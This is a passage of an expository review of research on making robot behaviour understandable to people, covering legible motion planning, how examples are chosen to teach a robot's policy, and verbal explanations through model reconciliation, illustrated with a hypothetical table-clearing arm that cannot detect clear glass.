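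## Can a robot's movements show its goal and its limits?

Well before the dish reaches the tumbler, the owner with her hand near the stop button has to decide whether to press it. That decision would be easier if the arm's first few centimetres of movement showed its goal. A designer can arrange this without a screen or a headset by changing the arm's path, but the path that shows the goal earliest is often not the most efficient one.

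### Two ways to be easy to follow

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties that people tend to assume go together. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal expects, and legible if it lets an observer who doesn't know the goal work it out quickly and confidently.

Suppose a jug and a plate stand close together at the far side of the table, with the plate on the right. Someone who knows that the robot's arm is going for the plate expects it to reach straight there. But for the first half of the movement, a straight reach for the plate looks much like a straight reach for the jug. If the arm swings out to the right first, an observer can rule out the jug early, although she would not have predicted that path. Legibility and predictability conflict only when the scene is ambiguous. If the plate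 is the only object on the table, a straight reach is both legible and predictable.

### A model of the observer

To plan legible motion, a robot needs some model of how people guess its goal. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, assume that people expect a robot to move efficiently. A goal then becomes less probable the more of a detour the path so far would be on the way to it. If the robot has moved from its start $S$ to a point $Q$, and all goals were equally likely beforehand,

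$$P(G \mid \text{path so far}) \propto e^{-\left[\,C(S \to Q) + V_G(Q) - V_G(S)\,\right]}.$$

Here $C(S \to Q)$ is the cost of the path so far, $V_G(Q)$ is the cost of the lowest-cost route from $Q$ to the goal $G$, and $V_G(S)$ is the cost of the lowest-cost route from the start to $G$. The sum in the brackets is the size of the detour.

In this example, shorter paths are better, and the robot's hand starts at $(0,0)$, with the plate at $(1,2)$ and the jug at $(-1,2)$. On the straight path to the plate, the hand passes through $(0.5,1)$. On an exaggerated path, it first moves diagonally to $(1,1)$ and then straight ahead to the plate.

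| | Straight path, at (0.5, 1) | Exaggerated path, at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Length so far | 1.118 | 1.414 |
| Detour if the goal is the plate | 0 | 0.178 |
| Detour if the goal is the jug | 0.685 | 1.414 |
| Probability of the plate | 0.66 | 0.77 |

The exaggerated path is only 8% longer than the straight path to the plate, but it is a very roundabout way to the jug. The probabilities depend on how heavily the observer counts a detour. If the observer gave each unit of length twice the weight, the probabilities would be 0.80 and 0.92.

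An early clue is worth more than a late one, because any path reveals its goal in the end. The legibility score therefore averages the probability of the true goal $G^*$ over the whole movement and gives early moments more weight:

$$\text{legibility} = \frac{\int P(G^* \mid \text{path up to } t)\, f(t)\, dt}{\int f(t)\, dt}, \qquad \text{for example } f(t) = T - t,$$

where $T$ is the duration of the movement. At constant speed, the straight path in the example scores about 0.61 and the exaggerated one about 0.65. The planner starts from the most efficient path and bends it little by little in whichever direction raises the score. Nobody tells it to exaggerate. Animators use the same trick, and here it comes out of the mathematics.

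The score also shows when bending the path won't help. If the plate is between a jug and a bowl, an arm that swings away from the jug seems to be reaching for the bowl, so the straight path is already the most legible. And if there is an obstacle near the plate, the planner may move the arm closer to the obstacle than people expect, to show that its goal is the plate and not the jug. Both problems would be common on a crowded dinner table.

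### What people made of it

Dragan and Srinivasa tested these ideas with videos in which a dot on a screen, a person with the head cropped out, or a two-armed robot called HERB reached for one of two neighbouring objects. They recruited 432 people online. Some imagined the movement they expected and then rated how well each video matched it. Others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal, and faster correct answers earned higher scores.

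People who saw the legible paths scored 6.75 on average, and those who saw the predictable ones scored 5.73 (p = .019). Random guessing would have scored 2.5. The effect was small, and it was weakest for the human character, perhaps because people have firm ideas about how a person should move.

The predictable paths matched people's expectations better by 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, but not for HERB. To find out why, Dragan and Srinivasa asked five more people how they thought HERB would reach. Each gave a different answer, and none described the straight line that a planner might assume everyone expects. One thought HERB's hand was so big that it would have to come in from the side to avoid knocking over the other object. Another also expected it to come from the side, but because a robot would be more careful than a person. A third expected it to move one joint at a time, a fourth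 thought it would grasp the bottle from above, and the fifth imagined it pushing against the other object for support.

Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015), in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, report that legible motion led to more fluent teamwork than predictable motion, and that motion planned with no regard for an observer harmed coordination. Other studies, cited in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025), found that legible motion can make people feel safer and trust a robot more. This is both helpful and risky for a supervisor, because the arm can signal clearly that it is heading for the plate while the serving dish it carries is on course to hit a tumbler it hasn't detected.

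### Too much exaggeration

According to the formula, more exaggeration is always better. If the hand in the example went ten units to the right, to $(10,1)$, the probability that its goal is the plate would rise to 0.88, though the whole route would be more than eight times as long as the straight one. The formula doesn't penalize this detour because the cost of the path so far is the same for both goals and cancels out. The imaginary observer also considers only those two goals, and not the possibility that the arm is broken or going somewhere else.

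Real observers do wonder about this, so Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, set an upper limit $\beta$ on the cost of the whole path and let the planner exaggerate only within it. To choose $\beta$, they compared seven versions of a dot's movement, from a straight line to a very wide curve, using answers from 297 people. Legibility rose until $\beta$ reached 40 and then levelled off. They had expected it to fall at the highest setting, 320, but found no significant drop. These values of $\beta$ are meaningful only in that simulation, where cost was based on squared speed.

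The scoring had hidden a problem with the widest curve, because most people who saw it either stopped the video almost at once or waited until the end, so their answers showed little about the middle of the movement. In a follow-up, 90 people watched exactly half of the movement before guessing. They were most confident and most often right with the moderate curve, while those who saw the widest one were much more inclined to think the dot was heading for neither goal (p < .001).

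A supervisor could reach that point sooner than someone watching a dot. An owner who doesn't know that her robot arm is designed to exaggerate its movements may press stop when it swings wide, just as she might if a stiff joint caused the swing.

### Getting used to how a robot moves

A designer could leave the robot's motion unchanged and let people get used to it. In Dragan and Srinivasa's *Familiarization to Robot Motion*, 25 people watched 13 videos of the robot HERB reaching for a bottle at different places on a table. Before and after watching, they looked at six test situations and, for each one, chose the movement they expected from three videos. Only one of the three showed how HERB would actually move.

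The researchers then repeated the experiment with 24 new people and a less natural way of moving. They changed the planner's penalties so that HERB used its shoulder more and its wrist less, the opposite of what people do when they reach.

| HERB's motion | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Fairly natural | 62% | 77% |
| Less natural | 34% | 48% |

People ended up much better at predicting the natural motion, mostly because they were already better at it before the videos. They improved by almost the same amount with both motions, 15 points and 14. The second test was also harder, because the wrong answers included the natural movement whenever it was different enough from HERB's real one. In those cases, 48% of people still chose the natural movement after the videos, while 43% chose the real one.

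People who watched 21 videos of the less natural motion did no better than those who watched 13, and those who watched 29 did somewhat worse. Even with the natural motion, people improved only when the bottle stood where they had seen it before, not in new positions at the edge of the table. An owner who has watched her robot arm clear the near end of the table for a month may therefore still misjudge how it reaches into the far corner.

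*Varying How We Teach* (Horter, Glassman and colleagues, 2023) reports better results with a stranger motion, in which a robot arm turned one joint at a time, starting with the wrist. Among people who had seen no examples, nearly all chose the natural alternative, and only 2% of choices were correct. Another group watched 14 videos of the correct motion and chose it 52% of the time. A third group watched pairs of videos, one correct and one wrong, from half as many positions, and reached 70%.

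The gap between 52% and 70% could be chance (p = .08). Horter and colleagues found a clearer difference in new situations (72% versus 50%), but their calculation seems to count each person twice, which would overstate the certainty. The third group had also practised telling apart two of the three motions in the test. Still, the jump from 2% to 52% suggests that people can learn a very unnatural motion if it follows a rule they can put into words, such as "wrist first". HERB's preference for its shoulder is much harder to describe. The same idea extends to choosing whole situations to show people, not just movements.

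Familiarity also made people bolder. Dragan and Srinivasa asked 16 people to stand as close to HERB as they could while staying confident that its arm wouldn't hit them. After watching the videos, they stood 19 centimetres closer on average. Their average position was then almost exactly at the safe distance, but eight of the 16 stood too close. With so few people, the increase in risky positions was not quite significant (p = .059). Their stated comfort barely changed (from 6.52 to 6.56 out of 7), so a questionnaire would not have revealed the danger. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that less predictable motion might sometimes be safer because people keep away from it. For an industrial arm, a line on the floor would keep people away more dependably.

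### Looking before reaching

A robot arm usually stays still both when it is working out its next movement and when it has nothing to do. *Expressing Thought* (Takayama, Dooley and Ju, 2011) reports that even robotics researchers confuse the two and have narrowly avoided being hit when an arm suddenly darted out. Animators solve a similar problem by having a character look at something before reaching for it. Dooley, a Pixar animator, made clips in which a robot called PR2 did this. Before opening a door, for example, it looked around the handle and scratched its head. In some clips it also reacted to the result, rolling away briskly after a success or slumping off after a failure.

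The researchers showed the clips to 273 people online. The signs of forethought and the reactions both influenced how people perceived the robot, but the signs of forethought didn't make people significantly better at describing what it was trying to do (p = .37).

The test was crude. A description of the door scene counted as correct only if it contained "open" or "enter", so "It wants to get into the next room" would have been marked wrong. The questionnaire also had no question about when the robot would move, which someone standing next to a motionless arm needs to know. The animation may well help people predict that, but these results don't show whether it does. A small light that came on two seconds before each movement might work as well, and it would not suggest that the robot thinks things over as a person does.

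### A failed attempt that people can read

Motion can also show what a robot can't do. Booth, Sharma and colleagues note in *Revisiting Human-Robot Teaching and Learning Through the Lens of Human Concept Learning* that a robot that fails typically just stops. An owner who finds her robot arm motionless, gripping the handle of a casserole, can't tell whether the pot is too heavy, the arm is waiting for her, or the software has crashed.

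*Expressing Robot Incapability* (Kwon, Huang and Dragan, 2018) describes how a robot can show what it is trying to do and why it can't, by making an attempt that is bound to fail. The planner looks for a movement as similar to a successful one as the robot's limits allow. With the casserole, the gripper might stay where it is while the elbow and the rest of the arm rise as they would in a real lift. The owner would see that the robot is trying to lift the pot and that the pot is too heavy. Earlier robots had repeated the failing action or, if something blocked their way, moved back and forth in front of it. Kwon and colleagues found that people identified both the goal and the cause of the failure significantly better from the new movements than from repetition.

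The method works only if the robot's software has some record of the limit. The load on a motor can show that a pot is too heavy. But when the camera misses a tumbler, the software has no record of the miss, so the arm moves as smoothly as it does over an empty table. An owner who has learned that the robot visibly struggles with things it can't do might take that smoothness as a sign that nothing is wrong.

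### Guesses about the person watching

All these methods rely on a guess about the observer. A legible planner needs a model of which paths the observer considers efficient. The animator assumes the observer will read a drooping body as disappointment, and the designer of a failed-lift motion assumes the observer can imagine a successful lift. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that a robot could learn an observer's expectations from movements she demonstrates, but that would bring back the problems of teaching by demonstration.

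*SLOT-V* (2022) points out that earlier planners used observer models that researchers had written by hand, and proposes learning the model from examples instead. It also describes planners that account for the observer's position and what blocks her view. A swing to the right may show someone across the table whether the arm is reaching for the plate or the jug, but to someone sitting at the right-hand end it looks like the arm is coming towards her.

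When several people are in a room, a robot's path has to work for observers with different viewpoints. *Legibot* (2024) deals with a robot that delivers items to one person among many, so everyone it detects is both an observer and a possible destination. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) plans for several observers at once and can also make a path deliberately hard to read. Its planning is more advanced than its model of how people interpret movement, which still assumes that each observer predicts whichever goal the path would reach most efficiently.

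The original method is also hard to apply to robots that learn their movements, because it needs an explicit cost and a list of possible goals, and a learned policy may have neither. Researchers have therefore turned to diffusion models, which produce a movement by starting from random noise and refining it step by step. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) uses them to vary how clearly a movement shows its goal, and still measures the result with the 2013 score. In an earlier system, Legibility Diffuser, someone has to set by hand how legible the motion should be, and the system doesn't account for how ambiguous the scene is. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) aims to fix this by building information about the surroundings into the policy, so that the arm could reach straight for a plate on its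 own but exaggerate its movement when a jug stands beside the plate.

When a person and a robot share control, the robot has to infer the person's goal and help her reach it. An owner steering the arm with a joystick, for example, needs to know whether the software has correctly inferred what she wants. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) proposes that the arm's movement should show which goal the software has inferred, and that the amount of control the software takes over should show how confident it is. If the arm drifts early towards the jug when she wants the plate, she can correct it at once. The amount of control is easier to misread, since an owner who doesn't know the convention may blame a weak pull towards the plate on a faulty motor.

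## Can well-chosen examples teach people how a robot behaves?

A robot's maker can also leave its movements unchanged and choose which ones people see. Before the owner first uses the table-clearing arm, its app might show them ten short clips of it at work. Ten clips can't cover everything that might be on a dinner table, so the choice of clips matters a lot.

### What an owner sees by chance

Watching a robot in random situations teaches people little about its policy, because in most situations it would behave the same way under a different one. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, give the example of a self-driving car on an empty highway. The car stays in its lane at the speed limit whether it is aggressive or defensive, so a passenger can't tell which it is.

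Suppose one in 50 of the arm's movements shows how it treats obstacles. The chance that ten random clips include at least one of these is

$$1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 0.18.$$

The owner would need 114 clips for a 90% chance.

The choice of clips can also mislead people. In Sequeira and Gervasio's *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), 77 people watched clips of three learned policies with different strengths playing Frogger, a video game in which a frog has to cross a road and then a river. The researchers chose the clips in eleven ways. Clips of only bad moments made people underrate the best policy and think that all three failed equally. Clips of only good moments also gave an incomplete picture. A mixture of common and rare situations worked fairly well, but one clip of each of six kinds seemed to confuse people and left them least confident.

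The scoring was unfair to viewers in one respect. The researchers judged where a player needed practice by counting its deaths in each part of the game. One policy had received such a large penalty for drowning that its frog never jumped onto a log, so it never died in the river. A viewer who correctly said that it needed practice there would have counted as wrong.

Booth and colleagues cite this study for the claim that people anchor their view of a robot's ability on their first experiences with it, so later evidence changes their minds too little. But Sequeira and Gervasio didn't vary the order of the clips, so their experiment can't show this. Two other papers describe better evidence. *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020) refers to earlier work by the same group in which good or bad first impressions affected people's mental models of an intelligent system (not a robot)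 and their reliance on it. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a review, describes an experiment by Paetzel and colleagues with Furhat, a robot head. People formed an opinion of its competence within two minutes and kept it through all their sessions. However, one would also expect a stable opinion if the robot stayed equally competent. An experimenter could isolate anchoring by showing two groups the same ten clips of the arm, five successes and five failures, in opposite orders.

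### Situations that reveal the objective

One way to choose examples is to have software look for situations in which the robot's normal behaviour reveals what it is trying to achieve. This differs from legible movement, in which the robot exaggerates a single movement to show that movement's goal.

Huang, Held and colleagues treat the observer as someone doing inverse reinforcement learning on the robot. An objective is a list of weights $\theta$ on things such as speed and distance from other cars. In one version of their model, her belief after $n$ examples is

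$$P(\theta \mid \text{examples}) \propto P(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{n} e^{-\lambda d_i(\theta)},$$

where $d_i(\theta)$ is the distance between the path the robot took in example $i$ and the path it would have taken with weights $\theta$, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly such differences affect her. The software searches for the examples that give the robot's true weights the highest probability.

Suppose the owner thinks the arm is equally likely to be careful or hurried. On an empty table both kinds of arm would take the same path, so watching it leaves her belief that the arm is careful at 50%. If a jug stands near the direct route, a careful arm might pass 20 centimetres further from it than a hurried one. With $\lambda = 0.1$ per centimetre, seeing the wide path multiplies the weight of "hurried" by $e^{-2} \approx 0.14$, and that belief rises to 88%.

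The software chose a single example for a perfect reasoner, who would notice the slightest difference between two paths and could therefore rule out every wrong objective. People are less exact, so the researchers also built five models of observers who can't tell similar paths apart. In an online test, people watched the resulting examples with a simulated car, then saw six new traffic situations and chose which of four paths the car would take. After exclusions, 161 people remained.

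Examples chosen by the best of the five models taught people better than the single example did (p = .025). The researchers picked that model after seeing how all five performed, so the p-value overstates the evidence. In a follow-up, the model's examples did not significantly outperform eight random ones (p = .23).

This was partly because people generalised too far. If they had seen the car merge in front of another car but never behind one, they tended to assume that it always merged in front. In situations where it would merge behind, they did worse than people who had seen no merging at all. Huang and colleagues therefore required the examples to cover each of the car's strategies. The chosen examples then worked better than the random ones (p = .049), though this result doesn't allow for the number of comparisons they made. Similarly, the app should show the arm going round a jug and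 also passing straight by one when there is enough room.

The published comparisons can't show whether people's predictions of the car became more accurate, because they use a score that combines accuracy with confidence. Huang and colleagues scored each answer by the person's confidence, from 1 to 7, and made the score negative if the answer was wrong. Suppose two people each get three of six answers right. One gives a confidence of 4 every time and averages 0. The other gives 6 when she is right and 2 when she is wrong, and averages 2. She has a better idea of when to trust her predictions, which is useful, but they are no more accurate than the first person's.

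### Situations where the choice matters

*Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) suggests showing people the moments when a robot's choice of action makes a big difference. The researchers point out that a passenger can't tell from a self-driving car's good overall safety record which situations it can't handle. She needs to know what the car does when the one in front brakes hard, but not what it does on an empty road, where a slight change of speed has no consequences.

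Using a reinforcement learner's estimated value $Q(s,a)$ for each action, Huang and colleagues call a situation critical if the best action is much better than the average one:

$$\max_a Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_a Q(s,a) > t,$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions and $t$ is a threshold that the designer sets. Suppose the arm is carrying a serving dish towards a jug. Going round the jug has a value of 10, carrying straight on has −50 and lifting the dish slightly has −40. The average is about −26.7, so the gap is 36.7. On an open stretch of table, the three actions might have values of 10, 9 and 8, and the gap is only 1. With a threshold of 20, the app would show the jug and leave out the open table.

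Other methods compare the best action with the second best, which can produce a different selection.

| Situation | Action values | Best minus average | Best minus second best |
|---|---|---|---|
| One safe way past the jug | 10, −50, −40 | 36.7 | 50 |
| Open table | 10, 9, 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Two equally safe ways past the jug | 10, 10, −50 | 20 | 0 |

In the last row, the arm could go round either side of the jug, but it must not go straight ahead. Comparing only the two best actions would miss this danger, because both go round the jug.

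Both measures rely on the robot's own estimates. If a clear tumbler stands where the jug was, the true values may still be 10, −50 and −40, but an arm that doesn't detect the glass will estimate something like 10, 9 and 8. The app would then leave out the tumbler, the object the owner most needs to see. She could work out from the clips that the arm misses the glass only by noticing that none shows it avoiding one.

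People seem to be poor at noticing such gaps. In the first of two online experiments, 72 people learned about a policy for Pong, a game in which a paddle has to hit a ball. Five groups saw different sets of supposedly critical situations that the researchers had put together by hand, and a sixth group heard only that the policy won 95% of its games. People who saw the paddle make a wrong move trusted the policy much less. But people whose set lacked an important situation did not trust it significantly less than people who saw a correct set. Almost half of the people who saw the correct set still wanted to take control in an important situation, although they had watched the policy handle similar ones.

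The second experiment used two driving policies trained for different lengths of time. The better one crashed once in 700 steps and the worse one once in 640. Sixty people, in three groups, saw either ten critical situations per policy, random situations or a minute of continuous driving. They then said how likely they would be to take control in various traffic situations. Only those who saw the critical situations were significantly more inclined to take over from the worse policy than from the better one (p = .001). They also tended to rate the better policy as more trustworthy, but that difference was not significant.

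This is evidence that critical states help people decide when to intervene, which is part of calibrated trust. It doesn't show that people can predict what the car will do, because the researchers never asked them to. People who had seen critical situations were also less inclined than the other groups to take over from *either* policy, and the worse policy failed in at least two of the test situations. In those situations, the clips may have made people too willing to let it drive.

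### Situations where two policies disagree

After an overnight update, a robot's owner may want to know what has changed. Separate clips of the old and new policies' most critical moments could be useless for this. If both policies go round a jug in the same way, the clips will look alike, even if the policies differ everywhere else.

In *I Don't Think So*, Amitai and Amir (2021) choose situations in which two policies would act differently. One policy controls a simulation while the software repeatedly checks what the other would do. When their choices differ, the other policy takes over for a few steps, and the software records where it ends up. The software then returns the simulation to the point where the choices differed, and the first policy continues. Afterwards the two policies swap roles, because each leads to different situations.

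Many disagreements don't matter. A car may overtake on the left or the right and be in the same place ten seconds later. Amitai and Amir therefore compare where the two paths end. They scale each policy's value estimates to between 0 and 1, add the two estimates for each end point, and use the difference between the sums as the disagreement's importance. If the policies rate one end point at 0.9 and 0.8 and the other at 0.3 and 0.2, the importance is $1.7 - 0.5 = 1.2$. If both paths end in the same situation, it is 0.

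In the first experiment, 74 people tried to pick the better Frogger policy in each of three pairs. One group watched clips of the two policies disagreeing. The other watched clips from an earlier method, HIGHLIGHTS, which chose important moments for each policy separately. The disagreement group did significantly better on all three pairs. People in the HIGHLIGHTS group often rated the best policy lower, apparently because one of its clips showed the frog hopping between logs, which made it look indecisive.

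In the second experiment, 45 people watched clips of cars driving on a busy highway under different policies and judged which of two policies had more of a given trait. The disagreement clips helped significantly with only one pair of policies, mainly because the other method made an unlucky selection for that pair. All its clips of a car trained to keep its distance happened to show that car in the bottom lane, which is where the car it was being compared with had been trained to stay.

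The two kinds of clip did not produce a significant difference in confidence in either experiment. In the Frogger experiment, people made better choices without becoming more confident, which is preferable to the reverse. But nobody tested whether people could predict what a policy would do next, which is harder than choosing the better policy.

The method could help the owner check her teaching. If the arm behaves the same around glasses before and after her five extra demonstrations, the clips will show no difference there. She might take this to mean the lesson had failed, provided the app showed that it had tested scenes with glasses. The developer would have to run these tests in a simulation that reproduces the camera's trouble with glass, because nobody can restore a real kitchen to its exact state before a dish hit a tumbler.

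### Lining examples up

Booth and colleagues argue that researchers have paid too little attention to how people learn from examples. They reviewed 35 papers on teaching people about robots and teaching robots by feedback, including those on all three selection methods. They judged this work by two theories of human learning from outside robotics.

According to analogical transfer theory, people understand something new by matching it to something they already know. Matching the corresponding parts, called **structural alignment**, is easier when a display lines them up. Suppose one clip shows a robot using its old policy to carry a plate from the left past a jug, and another shows it using its new policy to carry a bowl from the right across an empty table. The owner can't tell which differences come from the update. If both clips start with the same plate and jug and play side by side,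 the first difference in movement stands out.

Booth and colleagues cite education studies in which mathematics students learned more from examples they could compare side by side than from examples shown one after another. They criticise methods that select moments for each policy separately, since the clips may have little in common, and prefer Amitai and Amir's display of both policies in a shared situation. That display may also explain part of the Frogger result, because the disagreement group saw the two policies together on one screen, while the other group saw them in separate videos. Showing both policies from the same randomly chosen starting points would reveal how much of the benefit came from the way the moments were selected.

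People can also compare a robot to the wrong thing. In *How to Understand Your Robot*, Booth, Sharma and colleagues say that people are likely to draw comparisons with human and animal behaviour, other robots and video games, any of which may lead to an inaccurate mental model.

Variation theory deals with how people learn which features of a situation matter. It says that they have to see a feature change before they can recognise its importance, and it prescribes four steps:

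1. **Repetition:** everything stays the same.
2. **Contrast:** the feature to be learned changes while everything else stays the same.
3. **Generalisation:** that feature stays the same while everything else changes.
4. **Fusion:** everything changes, as it does in ordinary life.

None of the 35 papers followed the whole sequence, but Booth and colleagues chose mostly well-known papers from leading venues, so other papers may have. Booth and colleagues are also inconsistent about what counts as contrast. They call it contrast to show one policy's critical states, but generalisation to show one policy in a range of revealing situations, as Huang, Held and colleagues do. Both methods keep the policy the same and change the situation. The label depends on which feature the designer wants people to learn, and the theory has no rule for choosing that feature.

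### A lesson about clear glass

For the table-clearing arm, the feature to teach is whether an object is transparent. The maker could film a lesson with unbreakable plastic tableware:

1. **Repetition.** A clear plastic tumbler wrapped in white paper stands between a serving dish and the tray. The arm carries the dish round it three times in a row.
2. **Contrast.** Someone removes the paper and puts the tumbler back in exactly the same place. The arm drives the dish straight into it. The two clips then play side by side.
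3. **Generalisation.** The arm hits a clear jug, a clear bowl and a clear wine glass, at different places on the table and while carrying different dishes.
4. **Fusion.** The table is set for an ordinary dinner, with clear and opaque objects mixed together. Before each movement, the owner says what the arm will go round and what it will hit.

An owner who saw only the third step might blame the shape of the objects or the end of the table where they stood. After the second step, she has good reason to blame the transparency, since nothing else changed. The last step should include something she hasn't seen, such as a glass of milk. If she predicts that the arm will detect it, she has learned something more useful than a rule about glasses. She should also rate her confidence, which the app should record separately from whether she was right.

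Support for this order comes mainly from research in education. Booth, Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people often learn without the full sequence, especially if they can already pick out the relevant feature. Horter and colleagues tested the contrast step on a robot arm with their pairs of correct and incorrect movements. The results were promising but uncertain, and they didn't test whether the order of the steps matters. Researchers could test this by showing one group this lesson and another the same clips in random order, then asking both to predict what the arm will do with a new set of tableware.

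The maker would also need to know about the problem with glass before filming, because software that relies on the arm's own estimates would leave out the tumbler. Someone has to find the weakness by testing the arm with many kinds of tableware, and could then choose the examples by hand.

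## Do explanations in words improve understanding?

A clip of the arm driving a dish into a clear tumbler shows the owner what will happen but not why. The maker could add a sentence, "The camera can't detect clear glass", which is easier to produce than a clip and also applies to glass jugs and bowls. How much the sentence helps her depends on whether it is true and on what she already believes about the arm.

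### The smallest useful correction

Some robots plan with an explicit model of the task, which lists the facts about the scene, the goal, what each action requires and changes, and the penalty for taking it. Such a robot can explain a plan by showing that no other plan in its model has a lower total penalty. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) calls this kind of explanation a soliloquy. It may satisfy an engineer who knows the robot's model, but other people judge the plan by their own model of the task, in which a different plan may be better.

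Write $C(\pi, M)$ for the cost of plan $\pi$ in model $M$, and $C^*_M$ for the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. If $M^R$ is the robot's model and $M^H$ is the person's idea of it, the plan needs explaining when

$$C(\pi, M^R) = C^*_{M^R} \quad \text{but} \quad C(\pi, M^H) > C^*_{M^H}.$$

In model reconciliation, the robot explains its plan $\pi$ by correcting the person's model of it, $M^H$, until $\pi$ is optimal in that model as well. Every correction has to come from the robot's own model, $M^R$, and the algorithm searches for the smallest set of corrections that achieves this.

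Suppose the arm carries three plates to the tray and leaves behind a blue glass, which its camera can detect. A plan gets 1 penalty point for each item carried and 5 for each item left on the table. The owner expects the arm to take all four items, for a total of 4 points, since leaving the glass gives $3 + 5 = 8$. But the arm can grip a glass only with soft pads, and changing its pads adds 6 points, so clearing everything would total 10. The owner doesn't know that glasses need soft pads, and she thinks changing pads adds 1 point. She also thinks the tray holds ten items, when it holds twelve.

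| What the arm tells her | Cost of clearing everything, in her model | Cost of leaving the glass |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 8 |
| Glasses need soft pads | 5 | 8 |
| Changing pads costs 6 | 4 | 8 |
| Both | 10 | 8 |

The smallest explanation has two parts, and both are needed. The arm leaves out the size of the tray because it doesn't affect the plan.

A minimal explanation may no longer be enough once the person learns more about the robot. In an example from Chakraborti and colleagues, a Fetch robot has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. If someone who knows none of this wonders why the robot tucks its arm, telling her that driving requires it is enough. But if she later learns that driving also requires a lowered torso, the plan will look wrong again, because she still thinks the robot has to lower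 it separately. Preventing this takes a longer explanation.

To find the smallest correction, the robot must know what the listener believes. Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the robot has her whole model, in the same formal language as its own, and that she is as good as the robot at finding the best plan. Neither assumption is realistic for a household. If the app wrongly assumes that the owner knows how much effort it takes to change pads, it will tell her only that glasses need them, and she will still think the arm should have taken the glass. There may also be several equally small explanations. According to *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), people value some explanations more than others, even when they are theoretically equivalent.

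Chakraborti and colleagues tested how efficiently their algorithms find explanations for randomly generated planning problems, which gives little evidence of whether people understand the explanations. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) describes a wheelchair-based robot arm that could explain why it wasn't offering an action, such as grasping a cup. In the pilot study, however, the experimenters gave the commands.

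The explanation is odder when the arm leaves a clear tumbler behind because its model, unlike the owner's, contains no tumbler. Deleting the tumbler from her model makes the plan the best one in both models. If the arm words this as a fact about the table ("There is no tumbler"), she can see that it is false. The arm could truthfully say "There is no tumbler on my list of objects", which tells her what she needs to know. This wording also fits the definition in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a later book that treats the person's model as her estimate of the robot's model.

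### Reasons or mechanisms?

The arm could explain why it took away a half-eaten dessert in terms of goals and beliefs: "I want every dish in the tray, and the bowl was still on the table." It could also describe the mechanism: "My training gave one point for each dish that reached the tray."

Explanations that refer to a robot's goals and beliefs share the advantages of the intentional stance, and people seem to expect them. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) sorts the explanations that people expected from robots. Many refer to what a robot knows, wants or has perceived, and some even mention feelings, such as a robot that was "fed up of being inside". In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025), people who considered scenes of a robot helping to clean a kitchen preferred concise explanations that gave the intention behind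 a confusing action and the relevant circumstances.

Explaining the mechanism can cover exceptions such as the glass of milk, and it is harder to misread. If the arm says "I didn't notice the tumbler," the owner may think its attention lapsed and expect it to be more careful tomorrow. She would know to expect the same failure if it said "The camera gets too little light back from clear glass." But most mechanical detail, such as the current in each motor, would be useless to her. A sensible compromise might be "I can't detect clear glass, because my camera relies on reflected light."

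None of this shows which kind of explanation helps people understand a robot better, because people can prefer an explanation without learning from it. The written messages about Pepper's senses, which come closest to describing a mechanism, had mixed results.

People are clearer about when they want an explanation. In *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?* (Wachowiak and colleagues, 2024), 186 people watched 16 videos of seven types of situation, from successful interactions to errors and things a robot couldn't do. They rated an explanation of why the situation had happened among the two best responses in every type except normal, successful behaviour. Apologies and requests for help suited fewer situations. In an earlier experiment, *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures* (2020), 372 people watched a robot fail to hand over a cup that was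 slightly out of reach. Participants thought the robot should explain itself in all six versions of the scene, whether or not it shook its head.

However, people may want an explanation too late. The kitchen study found that people wanted explanations more when an action surprised them. An owner who thinks the arm has seen the tumbler isn't surprised until the tumbler falls over, so an app that waits for her to ask will explain the problem after the accident. She may also want to ask something other than "why". In *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) collected 1,893 questions for household robots from 100 people and sorted them into 70 subcategories.

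### Trust went one way and prediction another

*A tale of two explanations* (Edmonds, Gao and colleagues, 2019) tested whether explanations helped people both trust a robot and predict what it would do. It compared a "mechanistic" display, which showed the robot's plan as a sequence of actions such as grasp, push and twist, with a "functional" display, which used colour to show how hard the gripper was pressing. The paper's terms don't match the distinction between mechanisms and reasons.

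The robot opened medicine bottles, some with safety caps. Each of 150 people, in five groups of 30, watched it succeed once and fail once. One group saw only the video, and three saw the plan, the forces or both as the robot worked. The last group read a short summary at the end of each video, which named the key actions. Everyone then rated how far they trusted the robot to open a bottle, from 0 to 100. Finally, they watched a new attempt without any display and repeatedly chose the robot's next action from eight options. Edmonds and colleagues published these averages:

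| Explanation | Trust | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7 | 48.1% |
| Plan and forces | 82.6 | 64.4% |
| Plan | 81.9 | 64.1% |
| Forces | 75.7 | 54.1% |
| Text summary | 70.1 | 59.3% |

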